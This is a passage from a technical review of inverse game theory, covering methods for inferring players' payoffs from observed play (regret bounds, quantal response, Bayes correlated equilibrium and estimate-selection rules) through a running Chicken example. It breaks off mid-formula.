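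In the experiment, (C, C), (C, D), (D, C) and (D, D) occurred with frequencies p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. Player 2 would have gained p₁x − p₃y per round by daring whenever it had given way, and p₄y − p₂x by giving way whenever it had dared. Its regret is the sum of whichever of these gains are positive. The table uses the frequencies that Duffy and Feltovich report and treats everyone in the second role as one player 2. The middle columns show what an agent that allowed no regret would infer, and the last column shows the regret of a player with the true payoffs, x = 2 and y = 3.

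| Recommendations | Sign of x and y | x/y (true value 0.67) | Regret, points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Positive | 0.44 to 0.92 | 0 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | Positive | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0 |
| None | Positive | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | Negative | 0.78 to 0.85 | 0.12 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | Negative | 0.63 to 0.70 | 0.07 |

Where subjects tended to follow the advice, the range includes the truth, even though they went against the advice in more than a quarter of their choices. Where they largely ignored it, the range is narrow and excludes the truth. In the last two rows, the agent would even conclude that player 2 wanted to copy the other driver. The players were choosing almost independently, and independent mixing does not reveal the sign of the gaps. So a slight tendency to choose the same action, well within what chance could produce, was enough to give the estimate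 the wrong sign.

The regret in the last column is small compared with average earnings of more than five points a round. An agent that allowed player 2 a regret of 0.13 points, about 2.5 per cent of those earnings, would have kept the true payoffs in every case. But its ranges would be wider, and in the last two rows it could no longer tell whether player 2 wanted to copy player 1 or do the opposite.

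An allowance for regret restricts the payoffs only if the agent has fixed their scale. Otherwise the agent could make any behaviour fit by shrinking the payoffs until every regret was below the limit. If we set y = 1 and allow a regret of 0.05, obedience to P implies only that x lies between −0.15 and 1.15.

#### Values and regrets of bidders

Payoffs in auctions have a natural scale because bidders pay in money. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos used this in 2015 to infer what a click on an advertisement is worth to a bidder. Hartline explains that equilibrium is a poor assumption here because the bids of regular advertisers often move in cycles and look like the output of algorithms. Nekipelov et al. assume only that a bidder could not have done much better by making one fixed bid throughout, and they treat the size of this shortfall, called regret, as a second unknown.

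Let v be the value of a click and r the bidder's regret. For any fixed bid z, let Δx(z) be the number of clicks the bidder actually received minus the number it would have received by bidding z, and Δp(z) the corresponding difference in payments, both averaged over the record. The data fit a pair (v, r) if

v · Δx(z) − Δp(z) ≥ −r for every z.

Each alternative bid rules out the pairs on one side of a straight line, and the pairs that remain form a convex set.

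Suppose a bidder received 10 clicks a day for $12. A lower bid would have brought 6 clicks for $5, and a higher one 14 clicks for $18. If v is the bidder's value per click and r is the daily regret, comparing the actual bids with the lower one gives v ≥ 1.75 − r/4, and comparing them with the higher one gives v ≤ 1.5 + r/4. No value fits with zero regret, because this bidder bought four clicks at $1.75 each but passed up four more at $1.50. The smallest regret that fits is $0.50 a day, with a value of $1.625 per click. If the analyst allows a regret of $1, the value can be anywhere from $1.50 to $1.75, and with $2, anywhere from $1.25 to $2.

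To get a single estimate, the analyst can choose the value with the smallest regret. This is a convention, and the data don't show that the bidder's regret was that low. If the analyst knows what every alternative bid would have earned, the set has no sampling error, because it describes this particular record.

Later work tested how well the approach predicts behaviour. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti assumed that values with lower regret were more likely, and that they predicted behaviour in several experiments with human subjects better than classical models did. Noti and Syrgkanis found that a related method predicted advertisers' behaviour in new conditions better than standard econometric methods did. These results are weaker evidence about the values themselves, which an outsider can't observe in a real auction.

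### Payoffs that change

Suppose player 1 gives way half the time, independently of player 2. On half the days, player 2 is in such a hurry that it dares regardless of what player 1 does, and on the other days it is so cautious that it always gives way. Over the whole log, the four joint actions are equally common. An agent that assumed stable payoffs would see a fully mixed equilibrium and conclude that player 2 was indifferent, with x = y, even though player 2 had a strict preference every day.

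If the agent knows what might have changed the payoffs, it can split the log accordingly, for instance into mornings and evenings, and compute a feasible set for each part. If no non-trivial payoffs belong to every set, and the difference is too large to be sampling error, the payoffs changed or another premise is false. The agent can replace stability with the weaker premise that the payoffs stay the same within each part, but this leaves less data for each estimate.

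In *PIE*, Chen, Hajiaghayi and colleagues wanted to infer the payoffs of terrorist groups from records too short to justify assuming that play had settled into a correlated equilibrium. They assume instead that a player chooses the action it most regrets not having taken, with each past event losing a fixed share of its weight every period. If that share is 10 per cent, an event ten periods old counts for about a third as much as a new one. They also allow actions that are only approximately best, which keeps the constraints linear.

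Nobody knows the true payoffs of these groups, so Chen and colleagues checked how well the inferred payoffs predicted behaviour. On one set of data, the median rank correlation between predictions and actual behaviour was 0.7, compared with 0.114 for the equilibrium-based method of Waugh and colleagues. The discounting in Chen and colleagues' method applies to the player's memory, while the payoffs stay fixed, so the method relaxes the equilibrium assumption more than the third premise.

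### Private information

Player 2 may also know something the agent doesn't, such as whether player 2 is in a hurry that day. Suppose player 2's gain from daring against a driver who gives way is x + 0.2 on half the days and x − 0.2 on the other half, while y is always 1. The agent sees play that follows P overall but doesn't know which days have the higher gain. What it can infer about x, the average gain, depends on who besides player 2 knows this.

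| What the agent assumes | Possible values of x |
|---|---|
| Player 2 knows which kind of day it is, and the mediator's advice doesn't depend on it | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Neither player 2 nor the mediator knows | 0 to 1 |
| Player 2 may know anything or nothing, and the advice may depend on the day | −0.2 to 1.2 |

In the first case, player 2 must be willing to obey the mediator on both kinds of day, so both x − 0.2 and x + 0.2 must lie between 0 and 1. In the last case, the mediator might recommend daring only on days when player 2 is in a hurry. Player 2 could then obey even if daring would be a mistake on average, so x can be negative.

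The last row uses a Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator knows the state of the world and can base its recommendations on it. Each player must expect to do best by obeying, averaged over the states that are possible given its own information and the recommendation it received. *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information* (Gualdani and Sinha, 2020) relies on a theorem by Bergemann and Morris that these equilibria cover exactly the behaviour that could arise under any information the players might have. An observer can therefore allow for everything the players might know without listing the possibilities. The computation is harder than before because the joint probabilities of states and actions are now unknown, as well as the payoffs. For each candidate payoff vector, the observer has to solve a linear program to see whether any such probabilities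 would explain the data.

Gualdani and Sinha apply the idea to single decision-makers and find in simulations that a wrong assumption about information can lead to estimates far from the truth. They also use survey data on the 2017 British general election, which support several conclusions about voters' preferences if one assumes that voters knew either everything relevant about the parties or nothing beyond the main policy issues. With no assumption about what voters knew, the data no longer clearly support those conclusions.

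Magnolfi and Roncoroni use Bayes correlated equilibrium to study whether firms enter a market. Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, compares this equilibrium with a stricter condition for McDonald's and Burger King in the United States. Under strong but common assumptions about what the chains know, the feasible set can be empty, so those assumptions are probably wrong. Without any assumption about what they know, the set is too large to be useful. Koh gets an informative set by assuming that McDonald's knows its own profits accurately, while Burger King may know nothing about the unobserved influences on its profits.

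Koh's stricter condition, Bayes stable equilibrium, requires that no firm wants to change its decision even after seeing the other's. This seems reasonable for restaurants that stay open for years next to their competitors. The condition reduced the volume of the feasible set to at most 5 per cent of what Bayes correlated equilibrium allowed. But it would be a bad assumption for Chicken. If player 2 could see player 1 give way before making its own choice, it would accept both (C, C) and (C, D) only if x were zero. An agent that made this assumption about P would reject the true payoffs, because P works only if neither driver knows what the other will do.

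### Preferences or irrationality?

Each premise so far has a weaker substitute, but every substitute still assumes something about how player 2 turns its payoffs into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot justify any such assumption. An observer sees only a player's actions, which depend on both what it wants and how it chooses, and many combinations of the two lead to the same actions.

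Player 2's obedience to P, for example, has at least three possible explanations. Player 2 may have the payoffs (5, 6, 1, 0)/12 and maximise them. It may have the payoffs −(5, 6, 1, 0)/12 and minimise them, always doing what is worst for itself. Or it may obey mediators out of habit, in which case its payoffs could be anything. The first two explanations make the same predictions in every game, so more data on behaviour cannot separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help either, because "minimise" takes no more words than "maximise", and the habit is simpler than both because it needs no payoffs.

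This is a strong argument against inferring preferences from behaviour with no other assumptions, but modest assumptions can help. If the agent assumes that player 2 would rather win ten dollars than lose them, seeing player 2 make that choice once rules out the player who always does its worst. A mediator can expose a habit of obeying by recommending something that a maximiser would refuse, as Duffy and Feltovich did with their fourth distribution. A sceptic could reply that player 2 has a more complicated habit, to obey only when the advice is an equilibrium for certain payoffs, but that habit contains the same payoffs the agent was trying to infer. It is harder to rule out more ordinary departures from the first premise in this way, such as random errors that become rarer as they reduce the player's payoff more (the logit model), or obedience meant to mislead an observer.

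Kashaev and Salcedo (2019) show in *Discerning Solution Concepts* that the problem can arise even when both competing explanations are reasonable. Two firms decide whether to enter a market, and each would earn η more if it were the only entrant. When either firm could profit by entering alone but not by entering alongside the other, their behaviour depends on how they deal with uncertainty. In one model, they play an equilibrium in which the more profitable firm enters, while in the other, both are cautious and stay out. The two models can produce exactly the same pattern of entry if η is smaller in the first than in the second.

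Suppose a government wants fewer markets with no firm, and offers to pay firm 1 for entering wherever firm 2 stays out. This subsidy always reduces the number of empty markets in the equilibrium model, but it can increase the number in the cautious model. Firm 2 used to enter some markets because it could be sure that firm 1 would not, and once the subsidy makes firm 1 a possible entrant, both may stay out. If the firms' costs follow independent standard normal distributions, the subsidy increases the number of empty markets whenever η in the cautious model is above about 0.67. An official who fitted the equilibrium model would find nothing wrong with it in the data and would expect fewer empty markets.

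Kashaev and Salcedo also give conditions under which an observer can tell such models apart and recover the payoffs. The observer needs a variable for each firm, such as the distance from a market to the firm's headquarters, that affects behaviour only by shifting that firm's profits. This variable must vary so widely that at its extremes a firm's decision no longer depends on its rival. At those extremes the observer can learn about profits without knowing which model is right, and can then use them to work out how the firms behave in the uncertain cases. The observer must also assume that the firms avoid actions that no reasonable belief could justify, and must make some assumption about how the unobserved part of costs varies. A record of two drivers following the same recommendations every day contains no variable that shifts one driver's payoffs in this way.

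## Opponents who choose with random error

An allowance for regret lets the agent tolerate mistakes, but it doesn't specify which mistakes are likely. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) starts from experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large, but their answers become nearly random as it shrinks. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied models of such errors to games, with expected payoffs in place of brightness.

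In the quantal response model, each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every action and takes the action with the highest total. A player's expected payoffs depend on how often the others take each action, and those frequencies depend on the others' expected payoffs. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities, one for each action of each player, that results when every player responds in this way to the others' probabilities. Players make mistakes, but each correctly anticipates how often the others make them. The errors can represent miscalculation, or influences on a player's payoffs that an observer has left out.

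In the most common version, the logit form, a player chooses action j with probability

Pr(j) = exp(λu_j) / Σ_k exp(λu_k),

where u_j is the expected payoff from j. The precision parameter λ measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. If λ is zero, the player chooses every action equally often. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer, and McKelvey and Palfrey prove that the equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

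With the true payoffs and λ = 33 for both players, Chicken has three quantal response equilibria. In the first, each player gives way half the time. In the second, player 1 gives way about 90 per cent of the time and player 2 about 10 per cent, and the third swaps these rates. If λ is 24 or less, only the first equilibrium remains.

### From choice frequencies to payoff gaps

If we divide the formula for D by the formula for C, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms then shows that the log-odds of daring equal λ times the expected gain from daring. If q is again the probability that player 1 gives way, then

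log[Pr(D)/Pr(C)] = λ[qx − (1 − q)y].

The agent can get q and the left-hand side from a record of play. It doesn't have to compute an equilibrium, and the equation is linear in the two unknown gaps, so the computational difficulty that worried Aguirre Salazar and colleagues doesn't arise.

Even when λ is known, one distribution gives only one equation for the two gaps. Suppose the record comes from the equilibrium in which player 1 gives way 90 per cent of the time and player 2 dares 90 per cent of the time. The log-odds are log 9, or about 2.2. If the agent knows that λ is 33, it learns that 0.9x − 0.1y is about 0.067. The true gaps of 1/12 satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0.1 and y = 0.233, as well as x = 0.05 and y = −0.217, which describe a driver who would rather crash than give way.

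A second record with a different q gives the second equation. If the same pair played the even mixture for another month, player 2's log-odds would be zero at q = 1/2, so x = y. Combining this with the first record gives λx = λy = 2.75. The agent then knows the size of both gaps up to the factor λ. It also knows their sign, which it could not learn from the even mixture alone.

In a larger game, each record gives n − 1 equations for player 2's m(n − 1) gaps. The agent therefore needs m records in which player 1's mixtures are linearly independent, meaning no mixture is a weighted sum of the others. Three such records are enough for rock-paper-scissors. Without errors, the agent needed exact ties between player 2's actions. Errors help because their frequency depends on how much better one action is than another.

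#### Errors under a mediator

A mediator can produce two values of q with one recommended distribution. Suppose player 1 always obeys P, and player 2 knows this but chooses with random error, with λ = 33. When player 2 hears D, it knows player 1 will give way, so q = 1. Its log-odds of daring are λx = 2.75, so it dares 94 per cent of the time. When it hears C, q = 1/2 and the log-odds are λ(x − y)/2 = 0, so it dares half the time.

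The agent doesn't see player 2's recommendations, but it can still work out how often player 2 dares after each one. When the agent hears D, player 2 must have heard C, and player 2 dares 50 per cent of the time. When the agent hears C, player 2 is equally likely to have heard C or D, and dares 72 per cent of the time. Since 72 is the average of 50 and player 2's rate after hearing D, that rate must be 94 per cent. The log-odds of the 50 and 94 per cent rates then give x = y, with both gaps positive. Perfect obedience to the same distribution was consistent with every ratio x/y from 0 to 1.

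### Payoffs and precision

These equations contain λ and the payoff gaps only as products. A player with λ = 33 and gaps of 1/12 therefore behaves exactly like one with λ = 2.75 and gaps of 1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) write in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that an observer cannot tell a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. An observer must already know λ to infer the size of the gaps from the frequency of errors.

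When λ is unknown, the agent can usually learn very little from a single record. If player 2 dares 90 per cent of the time at q = 0.9, the agent learns only that daring is better on average, so 0.9x > 0.1y. This leaves 180 of the 360 degrees of possible directions for (x, y), as many as a pure equilibrium does. An agent that ignored error and assumed a mixed Nash equilibrium would infer from the same record that x/y is exactly 1/9, but the true ratio is 1.

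The agent can choose a scale by convention, for example by setting y = 1. As shown earlier, requiring the payoffs to sum to one is not enough.

It could also assume that player 2 is as precise as player 1. In the record above, player 1 gives way nine times in ten when daring would lower its payoff by 0.067 on average, so its λ is 33. Using the same value for player 2 gives gaps of 1/12 in player 1's units. There is some evidence against assuming equal precision. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) reports that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that a single shared λ could not fit behaviour in asymmetric two-by-two games, and proposed a separate one for each player.

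The effect of a wrong λ depends on what else the agent has assumed. With two records and no other information, doubling λ from 33 to 66 halves both estimated gaps and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the agent can still predict which recommendations player 2 would prefer to obey. The ratio does change if the agent has only the record with q = 0.9 and knows from another source that y is 1/12. If it then assumes that λ is 66, it will estimate x/y at 0.56. If it assumes 16.5, it will estimate 1.89 and wrongly conclude that player 2 does better by daring when the recommendation drawn from P is to give way.

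### Theorems for zero-sum games

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out when the log-odds equations have a unique solution in zero-sum games with entropy regularisation. In these games, each player maximises its expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of its choice probabilities. The entropy term rewards players for spreading their choices, and machine-learning researchers often add it to encourage exploration. With this term, the best response is exactly the logit formula, and a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium of this kind.

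If the players have m and n actions, their log-odds provide m + n − 2 equations, but the game has mn payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume a linear model. The payoff at joint action (a, b) is φ(a, b)·θ, where φ(a, b) lists d known features of the joint action and θ lists d unknown weights. The equations become

Xθ = y/λ,

where X combines the features with the choice probabilities, and y now stands for the list of log-odds. If λ is known, θ is unique if and only if X has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. With ten actions each, one equilibrium can therefore determine at most 18 weights, compared with 100 separate payoffs.

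A model with a single weight illustrates the rank condition in Chicken, even though Chicken is not zero-sum. If the agent assumes that player 2's two gaps both equal θ, the log-odds are λ(2q − 1)θ. At q = 0.9 the coefficient on θ is 0.8λ, and the agent can solve for θ = 1/12. At q = 1/2 the coefficient is zero, so every θ fits.

The zero-sum assumption also lets an outsider learn about player 2's payoffs from player 1's choices. Anything added to player 2's payoff when player 1 takes a certain action is subtracted from player 1's payoff for that action, so it changes player 1's behaviour. An agent that knows its own payoffs does not need this, but in games that are not zero-sum it can apply the same method to player 2's equations alone.

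#### Estimation when λ is known

Liao and colleagues count how often each player takes each action, put these frequencies into X and y, and estimate θ by least squares. They prove that, with N observations, the squared error in the payoff matrix is at most of order (m² + n²)/N, apart from a term for the desired confidence level. The error itself therefore shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

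The guarantee applies only with enough data to estimate the frequency of the rarest action well, because the logarithm magnifies errors in small frequencies. In 100 rounds against a player who errs 10 per cent of the time, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.33. If the player errs 1 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 1, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the record contains no mistakes, in which case the estimated log-odds are infinite.

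In the first simulation, one player had four actions and the other had six, the model had two weights, and λ was 0.5. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the error in the payoffs fell at about the predicted rate. In the second, each player had six actions, the model had six weights, and the rank condition failed. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the predicted behaviour converged to the true behaviour. For such cases, Liao and colleagues construct the set of all weight vectors, up to a maximum length, that nearly satisfy the equations. With more data, the tolerance shrinks and the set approaches the true feasible set, which still contains more than one vector.

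Liao and colleagues also simulated a game with six steps, in which the players' actions affect the situation they face next. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in predicted behaviour by 66 per cent, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but the error in the payoffs by only 41 per cent, from 2.46 to 1.44. A 1/√N rate would have reduced both by 68 per cent. They say the results confirm that their method is consistent and sample-efficient, but the evidence is much better for behaviour than for payoffs.

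#### Estimation when λ is unknown

Virk and colleagues treat λ as another unknown and write it as a temperature, τ = 1/λ, so the equations become Xθ = τy. Multiplying θ and τ by the same positive number gives another solution, so they assume that the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is known and set it to 1.

They prove that θ and τ are then unique if and only if X has rank d and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. The second condition is redundant. If the players chose all their actions equally often, y would be zero, so Xθ would be zero for a θ of length 1, which is impossible if X has rank d.

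Their estimator first finds θ/τ by least squares, then chooses τ so that θ has the assumed length. In Chicken, the two records gave (λx, λy) = (2.75, 2.75), which has length 3.89. If the agent assumes that (x, y) has length 1, it estimates both gaps at 0.71 and λ at 3.89. If it knows the true length, √2/12, it recovers gaps of 1/12 and λ = 33.

Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in θ and τ both shrink like 1/√N, and their simulations match this closely. They also compared their estimator with the earlier method, which needs a value for τ. The games had ten actions per player and five weights, the true τ was 2, and each trial had 10,000 observations.

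| Value of τ used | Average error in θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 2 (the true value) | 0.140 |
| 4 | 1.045 |
| Estimated, with the length of θ set to 1 | 0.124 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true τ halves every weight, which alone produces an error of 0.5 because the true θ has length 1. Assuming twice the true τ produces an error of 1. The new estimator, given the correct length of θ, does as well as the old one given the correct τ. When Virk and colleagues gave it lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value, the estimated τ was wrong by the same factor, but the direction of θ remained accurate. Their method can therefore recover the relative importance of the features, but it can't measure the size of the stakes without being given the scale.

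### When the form of the errors is unknown

So far, the agent has known that the errors follow the logit formula. Haile and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game, provided each player takes every action at least occasionally. This remains true if the errors for different actions must be independent with mean zero, or if they must all have the same distribution.

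The copying driver described earlier can produce the record in which player 1 gives way and player 2 dares 90 per cent of the time. This driver's payoffs are (6, 5, 0, 1)/12, and daring loses 0.067 on average. If the driver values giving way correctly but overvalues daring by 0.1 nine times out of ten and undervalues it by 0.9 the rest of the time, the average error is zero and the driver dares 90 per cent of the time.

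The two errors can even have the same distribution. Suppose the error for giving way is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the error for daring is that number plus 0.1, minus 1 if the result exceeds 1. Both errors are then uniform between 0 and 1, but the error for daring is higher by 0.1 nine times out of ten and lower by 0.9 otherwise, as before. Subtracting 1/2 from both makes their means zero. Haile and colleagues conclude that data from a single game would then contain no information about the payoffs.

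Goeree and colleagues replied to an early draft of this argument by restricting behaviour directly. In their regular quantal response equilibrium, a player takes every action with positive probability, choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. In one version of matching pennies, where a player wins 9 instead of 1 for one of the two matches, only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice frequencies satisfy these conditions.

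The last condition rules out the copying driver above, because that driver dared more often than not even though daring was worse on average. It implies that 0.9x > 0.1y, which is all the agent could learn from the logit formula with an unknown λ. So with two actions and one record, the logit formula adds nothing to the assumption that better actions are more common.

With three or more actions, that assumption can fail for fairly ordinary errors. Goeree and colleagues give an example with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and normally distributed errors, whose variance is 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the other two. The player almost never chooses the middle action but often chooses the worst, about half the time according to Goeree and colleagues, although these variances imply about a quarter. They know of no systematic evidence of such behaviour.

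#### Comparing games

Haile and colleagues propose comparing behaviour across games while assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. An action should then become more common when its expected advantage grows. If player 1 gives way more often, player 2's expected gain from daring changes in proportion to x + y. An agent that sees player 2 dare 50 per cent of the time at q = 1/2 and 90 per cent at q = 0.9 can therefore conclude that x + y is positive. This rules out the copying driver without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution.

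The assumption that errors stay the same can be wrong. Suppose player 2's λ doubles from 33 to 66 between a record with q = 0.9 and one with q = 0.25. Player 2's log-odds are then 2.2 in the first record and −2.75 in the second. An agent that assumed a constant λ would estimate x/y at 0.64, when the true value is 1. Haile and colleagues mention one experiment in which a single distribution of errors explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. In other experiments, a fixed distribution did badly, or the best-fitting one changed as players gained experience.

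Errors may also grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues remark that people are unlikely to make a 25-cent error in a decision about pennies but often make one in a decision about hundreds of dollars. For positive payoffs, they discuss a rule in which the odds of one action over another equal the ratio of their expected payoffs, raised to some power. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change these odds, but adding to the payoffs does. At q = 0.9 and with a power of 5, a player 2 with the true payoffs would dare 69 per cent of the time, while one with the equivalent payoffs (0, 1, 6, 5)/12 would dare 99 per cent of the time. Under the logit formula, these two players behave identically. Whether we can infer from errors how much player 2 cares about player 1's action therefore depends on which rule generates them.

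Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how an experimenter can estimate the shape of the error distribution instead of assuming it. They hold one player's payoffs fixed and vary the opponent's, which changes q. The player's expected gain from choosing one action over the other is linear in q, so changes in the player's choices as q varies reveal the distribution of its errors. Repeating this with different payoffs for the player should produce the same distribution, and if it doesn't, the model is wrong.

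If player 2's errors favour neither action, an agent that wants only the ratio x/y doesn't need the logit formula or λ. Player 2 then dares exactly half the time when its expected gain from daring is zero, so the agent can look for the value of q at which player 2 dares half the time and use the earlier formula for an indifferent player, x/y = (1 − q)/q.

Hoelzemann and colleagues applied their method to a laboratory version of matching pennies. They strongly rejected the logit formula, because very small and very large errors were more common than it predicts and moderate ones less common. They rejected quantal response for about 70 per cent of participants under the usual strong assumptions, but for only 30 per cent when they allowed flexible payoffs and errors for each participant.

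They also found that participants chose the action at the top of the screen too often. A bias like this can mislead the agent however many values of q it observes. If player 2 chooses as though daring were worth β more than it is, its perceived gain from daring is

qx − (1 − q)y + β = q(x + β) − (1 − q)(y − β),

so it behaves exactly like an unbiased player with gaps x + β and y − β. With true gaps of 1/12 and a bias of 1/24, the agent would estimate x/y at 3 instead of 1. It would still predict player 2's choices correctly until the two actions swapped places on the screen. Hoelzemann and colleagues could separate the bias from the payoffs because they set the payments themselves and included games in which the payments for the two actions were reversed.

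## Rules for choosing one estimate among many

An agent can predict some of player 2's behavior without choosing a single payoff vector. Every vector that explains obedience to P has y ≥ x ≥ 0, and a player 2 with any such gaps would also obey a coin toss between the two pure equilibria. But the vectors lead to different predictions for the distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). A player 2 told to give way would obey it only if x/y is at most 1/2, and obedience to P is consistent with any ratio from 0 to 1.

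In that case, the agent has to pick one vector to make a prediction or to run software that computes an equilibrium from payoffs. The obedience inequalities can't narrow the choice any further, so any rule for picking adds an assumption, even when it looks like a technical detail. Tsai and Han's tension rule was one example. The table applies several rules that are more widely used to P.

| Rule | Estimate of x/y | Would player 2 obey (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0)? |
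|---|---|---|
| Shortest payoff vector with y = 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Shortest payoff vector with x + y = 1 | 1 | No |
| Vector furthest inside the feasible set | 0.41 | Yes |
| Average ratio under a bell-curve prior | 0.44 | Yes |
| True payoffs | 1 | No |

### Short vectors and even vectors

A common rule in statistics is to prefer the smallest numbers that explain the data. Here that means minimising the length of the payoff vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) subject to the obedience inequalities. The problem is convex, so standard solvers can solve it quickly. It has exactly one solution, but the rule doesn't guarantee that this solution is close to the true payoffs.

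The shortest vector that satisfies the inequalities is the all-zero vector, so the user has to exclude it. Requiring the payoffs to sum to one only replaces the all-zero vector with another constant vector, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which Kuleshov and Schrijvers's entropy rule also selects.

Fixing the size of the gaps excludes constant payoffs, but the result depends on how the user fixes it. For given gaps x and y, the shortest vector is (−x/2, x/2, y/2, −y/2), and its squared length is (x² + y²)/2. This length is smallest at x = 0 if the user sets y = 1, and at x = y = 1/2 if the user sets x + y = 1. The two conventions lead to opposite ends of the range, even though each seems only to choose a unit. The second gives the true ratio by luck.

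The entropy rule has the same weakness. Suppose the payoffs are non-negative and sum to one, and the user fixes the gap c − d at some positive value. Entropy is then highest when a and b are equal, whatever their sum, so the rule selects payoffs under which player 2 gains nothing by daring.

The shortest vector also sets the amounts w(i), which no one can infer from any equilibrium. Its payoffs average zero over player 2's own actions, whether player 1 gives way or dares. A user who took these payoffs literally would think that player 2, on average over its own actions, didn't care what player 1 did.

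### The incenter

In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) choose the incenter, the payoff vector furthest inside the feasible set. They measure distance by angle because multiplying a payoff vector by a positive number does not change behaviour. For player 2 in Chicken, the feasible directions run from 45 to 90 degrees in the plane of (x, y). The incenter is halfway between these, at 67.5 degrees, where x/y = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

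In larger games, a convex program finds the incenter. Each inequality has the form n · θ ≥ 0, where θ lists the unknown payoffs and n lists the known coefficients. The program looks for the shortest θ such that

n · θ ≥ ‖n‖ for every inequality,

where ‖n‖ is the length of n. Dividing n · θ by ‖n‖ gives the distance from θ to the edge that this inequality defines. So the program keeps θ at least one unit from every edge while making it as short as possible, which makes its smallest angle to an edge as large as possible. In Chicken, the constraints are x ≥ 1 and y − x ≥ √2, and the solution is x = 1 and y = 1 + √2.

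The main argument for the incenter is that small errors in the observed behaviour hardly affect it. Suppose the frequencies in the agent's log are (0.35, 0.33, 0.32, 0) instead of P. The inequality y ≥ x becomes y ≥ 1.09x, which excludes the true payoffs, but the incenter only moves from 0.41 to 0.39. In Chicken, the incenter also has the smallest worst-case error, because no feasible direction is more than 22.5 degrees away. With more unknowns, it may not have the smallest worst-case error, because the point furthest from the sides of a long, thin set may be far from its ends.

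The true payoffs in Chicken lie on the edge of the wedge, so they are as far from the incenter as they can be. An agent that used the incenter would therefore underestimate how tempted player 2 is to dare, as it would with the vectors from the middle of the wedge described earlier. The incenter suits cases where nobody has pushed the players to the limit of what they will accept.

The incenter also depends on the units of the parameters, because rescaling a parameter changes the angles between directions. If the analyst wrote y as 10s and treated x and s as the unknowns, the feasible directions would run from about 6 to 90 degrees. The incenter would then have x/s = 0.9, so x/y = 0.09.

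Cui and colleagues designed the method for Nash equilibria in games with many players or continuous actions, such as prices. Each alternative action adds an inequality constraint, so there may be infinitely many constraints. The method replaces these hard constraints with a loss function. For each observation, an algorithm finds the alternative action that most violates its constraint, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the violation, and repeats. The method also works if no parameters fit all the observations.

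They tested it on simulated markets, with 50 sets of true parameters and 500 exact equilibria for each. The average distance between the estimated and true parameters, after normalisation, was 0.663 when two firms competed on price and 0.562 when three firms competed on quantity. The best competing method scored 0.979 and 1.089. If the normalisation gives every vector length one, a distance of 0.6 means the estimate points about 35 degrees away from the truth, so even the better estimates were rough. The 0.663 and 0.562 come from a version that used extra knowledge about the game, a monotonicity condition that helps make the equilibrium unique. The version without this condition still beat the competing methods.

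### A prior over payoffs

A Bayesian multiplies each payoff vector's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under that vector. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the average of the resulting distribution has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate.

Suppose the agent starts from the bell-curve prior used earlier, centred on zero, and treats P as equally likely under all payoffs that permit it. After seeing obedience to P, it considers every direction in the wedge equally likely. The ratio x/y then has a mean of 0.44 and lies between 0.04 and 0.92 with 90 per cent probability. The agent would assign a 59 per cent chance to player 2 obeying (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). This probability is more useful than the plain "yes" in the table because it shows how little the agent knows.

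Many methods report only the most probable vector in the distribution. With this prior, that vector is the shortest one that fits, because the bell curve is highest at zero. The shortest-vector rule is therefore equivalent to this Bayesian rule, and both have the same problem with the all-zero vector.

The likelihood is harder to justify than the prior. Payoffs determine which distributions are equilibria, but not how often a mediator would choose each one. Lin, Adams and Beling point out that the right likelihood is unclear when a game has several equilibria. For three of the five rules of play they study, they derive linear conditions under which the observed behaviour is the only equilibrium of its type, then look for the most probable payoffs that meet those conditions. They have no such conditions for the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff.

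The choice of likelihood can matter more than anything else. If the agent assumed that the mediator always maximises the total payoff, it would conclude that x/y is exactly 1, regardless of its smooth prior over the wedge.

### When no payoffs fit exactly

Real players make mistakes, and observers mismeasure what they do, so the data may not be an equilibrium under any non-trivial payoffs. The agent then needs a way to measure how badly each candidate set of payoffs fits the data.

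Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, use the amount that the players could have gained by changing their actions. If the players took the joint action a, the loss is

Σ_i max_{a_i′} [u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a)],

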